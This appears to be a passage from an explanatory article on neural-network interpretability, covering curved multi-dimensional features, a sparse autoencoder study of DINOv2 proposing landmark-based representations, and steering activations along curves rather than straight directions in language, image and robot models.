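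The loop is the more compact description, and it includes the order of the orientations, which a list of detectors leaves out. But the researchers only varied the input and observed the activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether later layers use the loop as a unit. The handmade curve circuit of 2021 worked with individual neurons. The loop also shows that a feature with one degree of freedom can take up many dimensions. Its three leading harmonics take up six and still leave 11% of the variance unexplained. A block with two to four directions would have missed much of this feature or split it.

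### Landmarks instead of directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, started from the old formula and looked for places where it fits badly. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 atoms on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 has an activation vector with 768 entries for each small patch of an image. With eight atoms per patch, the autoencoder explained over 88% of the variance. Many atoms were easy to interpret. Some marked the edges of objects. Others were active only in images that contained a certain object, and were active everywhere in those images except on the object.

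The atoms overlapped more than random directions would. Some pointed in opposite directions and seemed to be two ends of one scale, and a few were active almost everywhere and encoded the patch's position. The researchers take this as evidence against describing activations as a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular directions. It is weaker evidence against sums of directions in general, because the toy models of superposition had already produced opposite pairs, and networks trained on correlated features can benefit from overlapping directions.

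Their alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, treats a concept as a landmark point or the region around it. A token's vector is then a sum of several mixtures of landmarks, such as one between kinds of animal and one between colours. The idea comes from attention, where each head outputs an average of several vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. If the vectors are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the output is (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the output stays inside the triangle formed by the three points. Adding the outputs of several heads gives a sum of points, one from each head's region.

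This argument shows that attention can produce such sums, but not that the network has a fixed set of landmarks, because the network calculates the corners of each region from the image. Fel, Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They also prove that one generally can't recover the separate regions from the final activations alone. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. Researchers would need to look at the individual attention heads to tell which shapes were summed.

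### Steering along a curve

If a feature is curved, adding a fixed direction is a poor way to change it. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the halfway point of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where the day is almost undetermined. A path along the circle stays 1 from the centre and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The difference is small over short distances, since the halfway point between Monday and Tuesday is still 0.90 from the centre. Adding a large multiple of a direction also takes the vector outside the circle. *Into the Rabbit Hull* argues similarly that once a vector has reached a landmark, pushing it further can only move it away from normal activations.

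Experiments so far show that steering along a curve works, but give little evidence that it works better than steering along a straight direction. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activation vectors through a series of average positions, for example from cold temperatures to hot ones, in short straight steps. The probabilities of words such as "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. But they list temperature as a straight line, so steering along its manifold is the same as steering along a direction. For days of the week, a smooth change in probability doesn't show that the points between days mean anything. Gupta and colleagues also found abrupt changes when they steered the same model around the weekday circle from an earlier layer.

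Fel and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a picture of a pretzel and steered it by setting a block for pretzels to different positions that had occurred in normal use. The resulting pretzels had different twists and braids. For hats and cups of coffee, they fitted a flexible grid to the cloud of normal positions and generated one image for each grid point. Images from neighbouring grid points were similar, and all the images showed the right kind of object. The researchers judged these results by eye and did not measure them against steering along a straight line.

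*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares block-sparse featurizers with sparse autoencoders in models that control robots. It trains the sparse autoencoders on much more data than earlier work on robot models did, which makes the comparison fairer to them and to the single directions they use to represent features.
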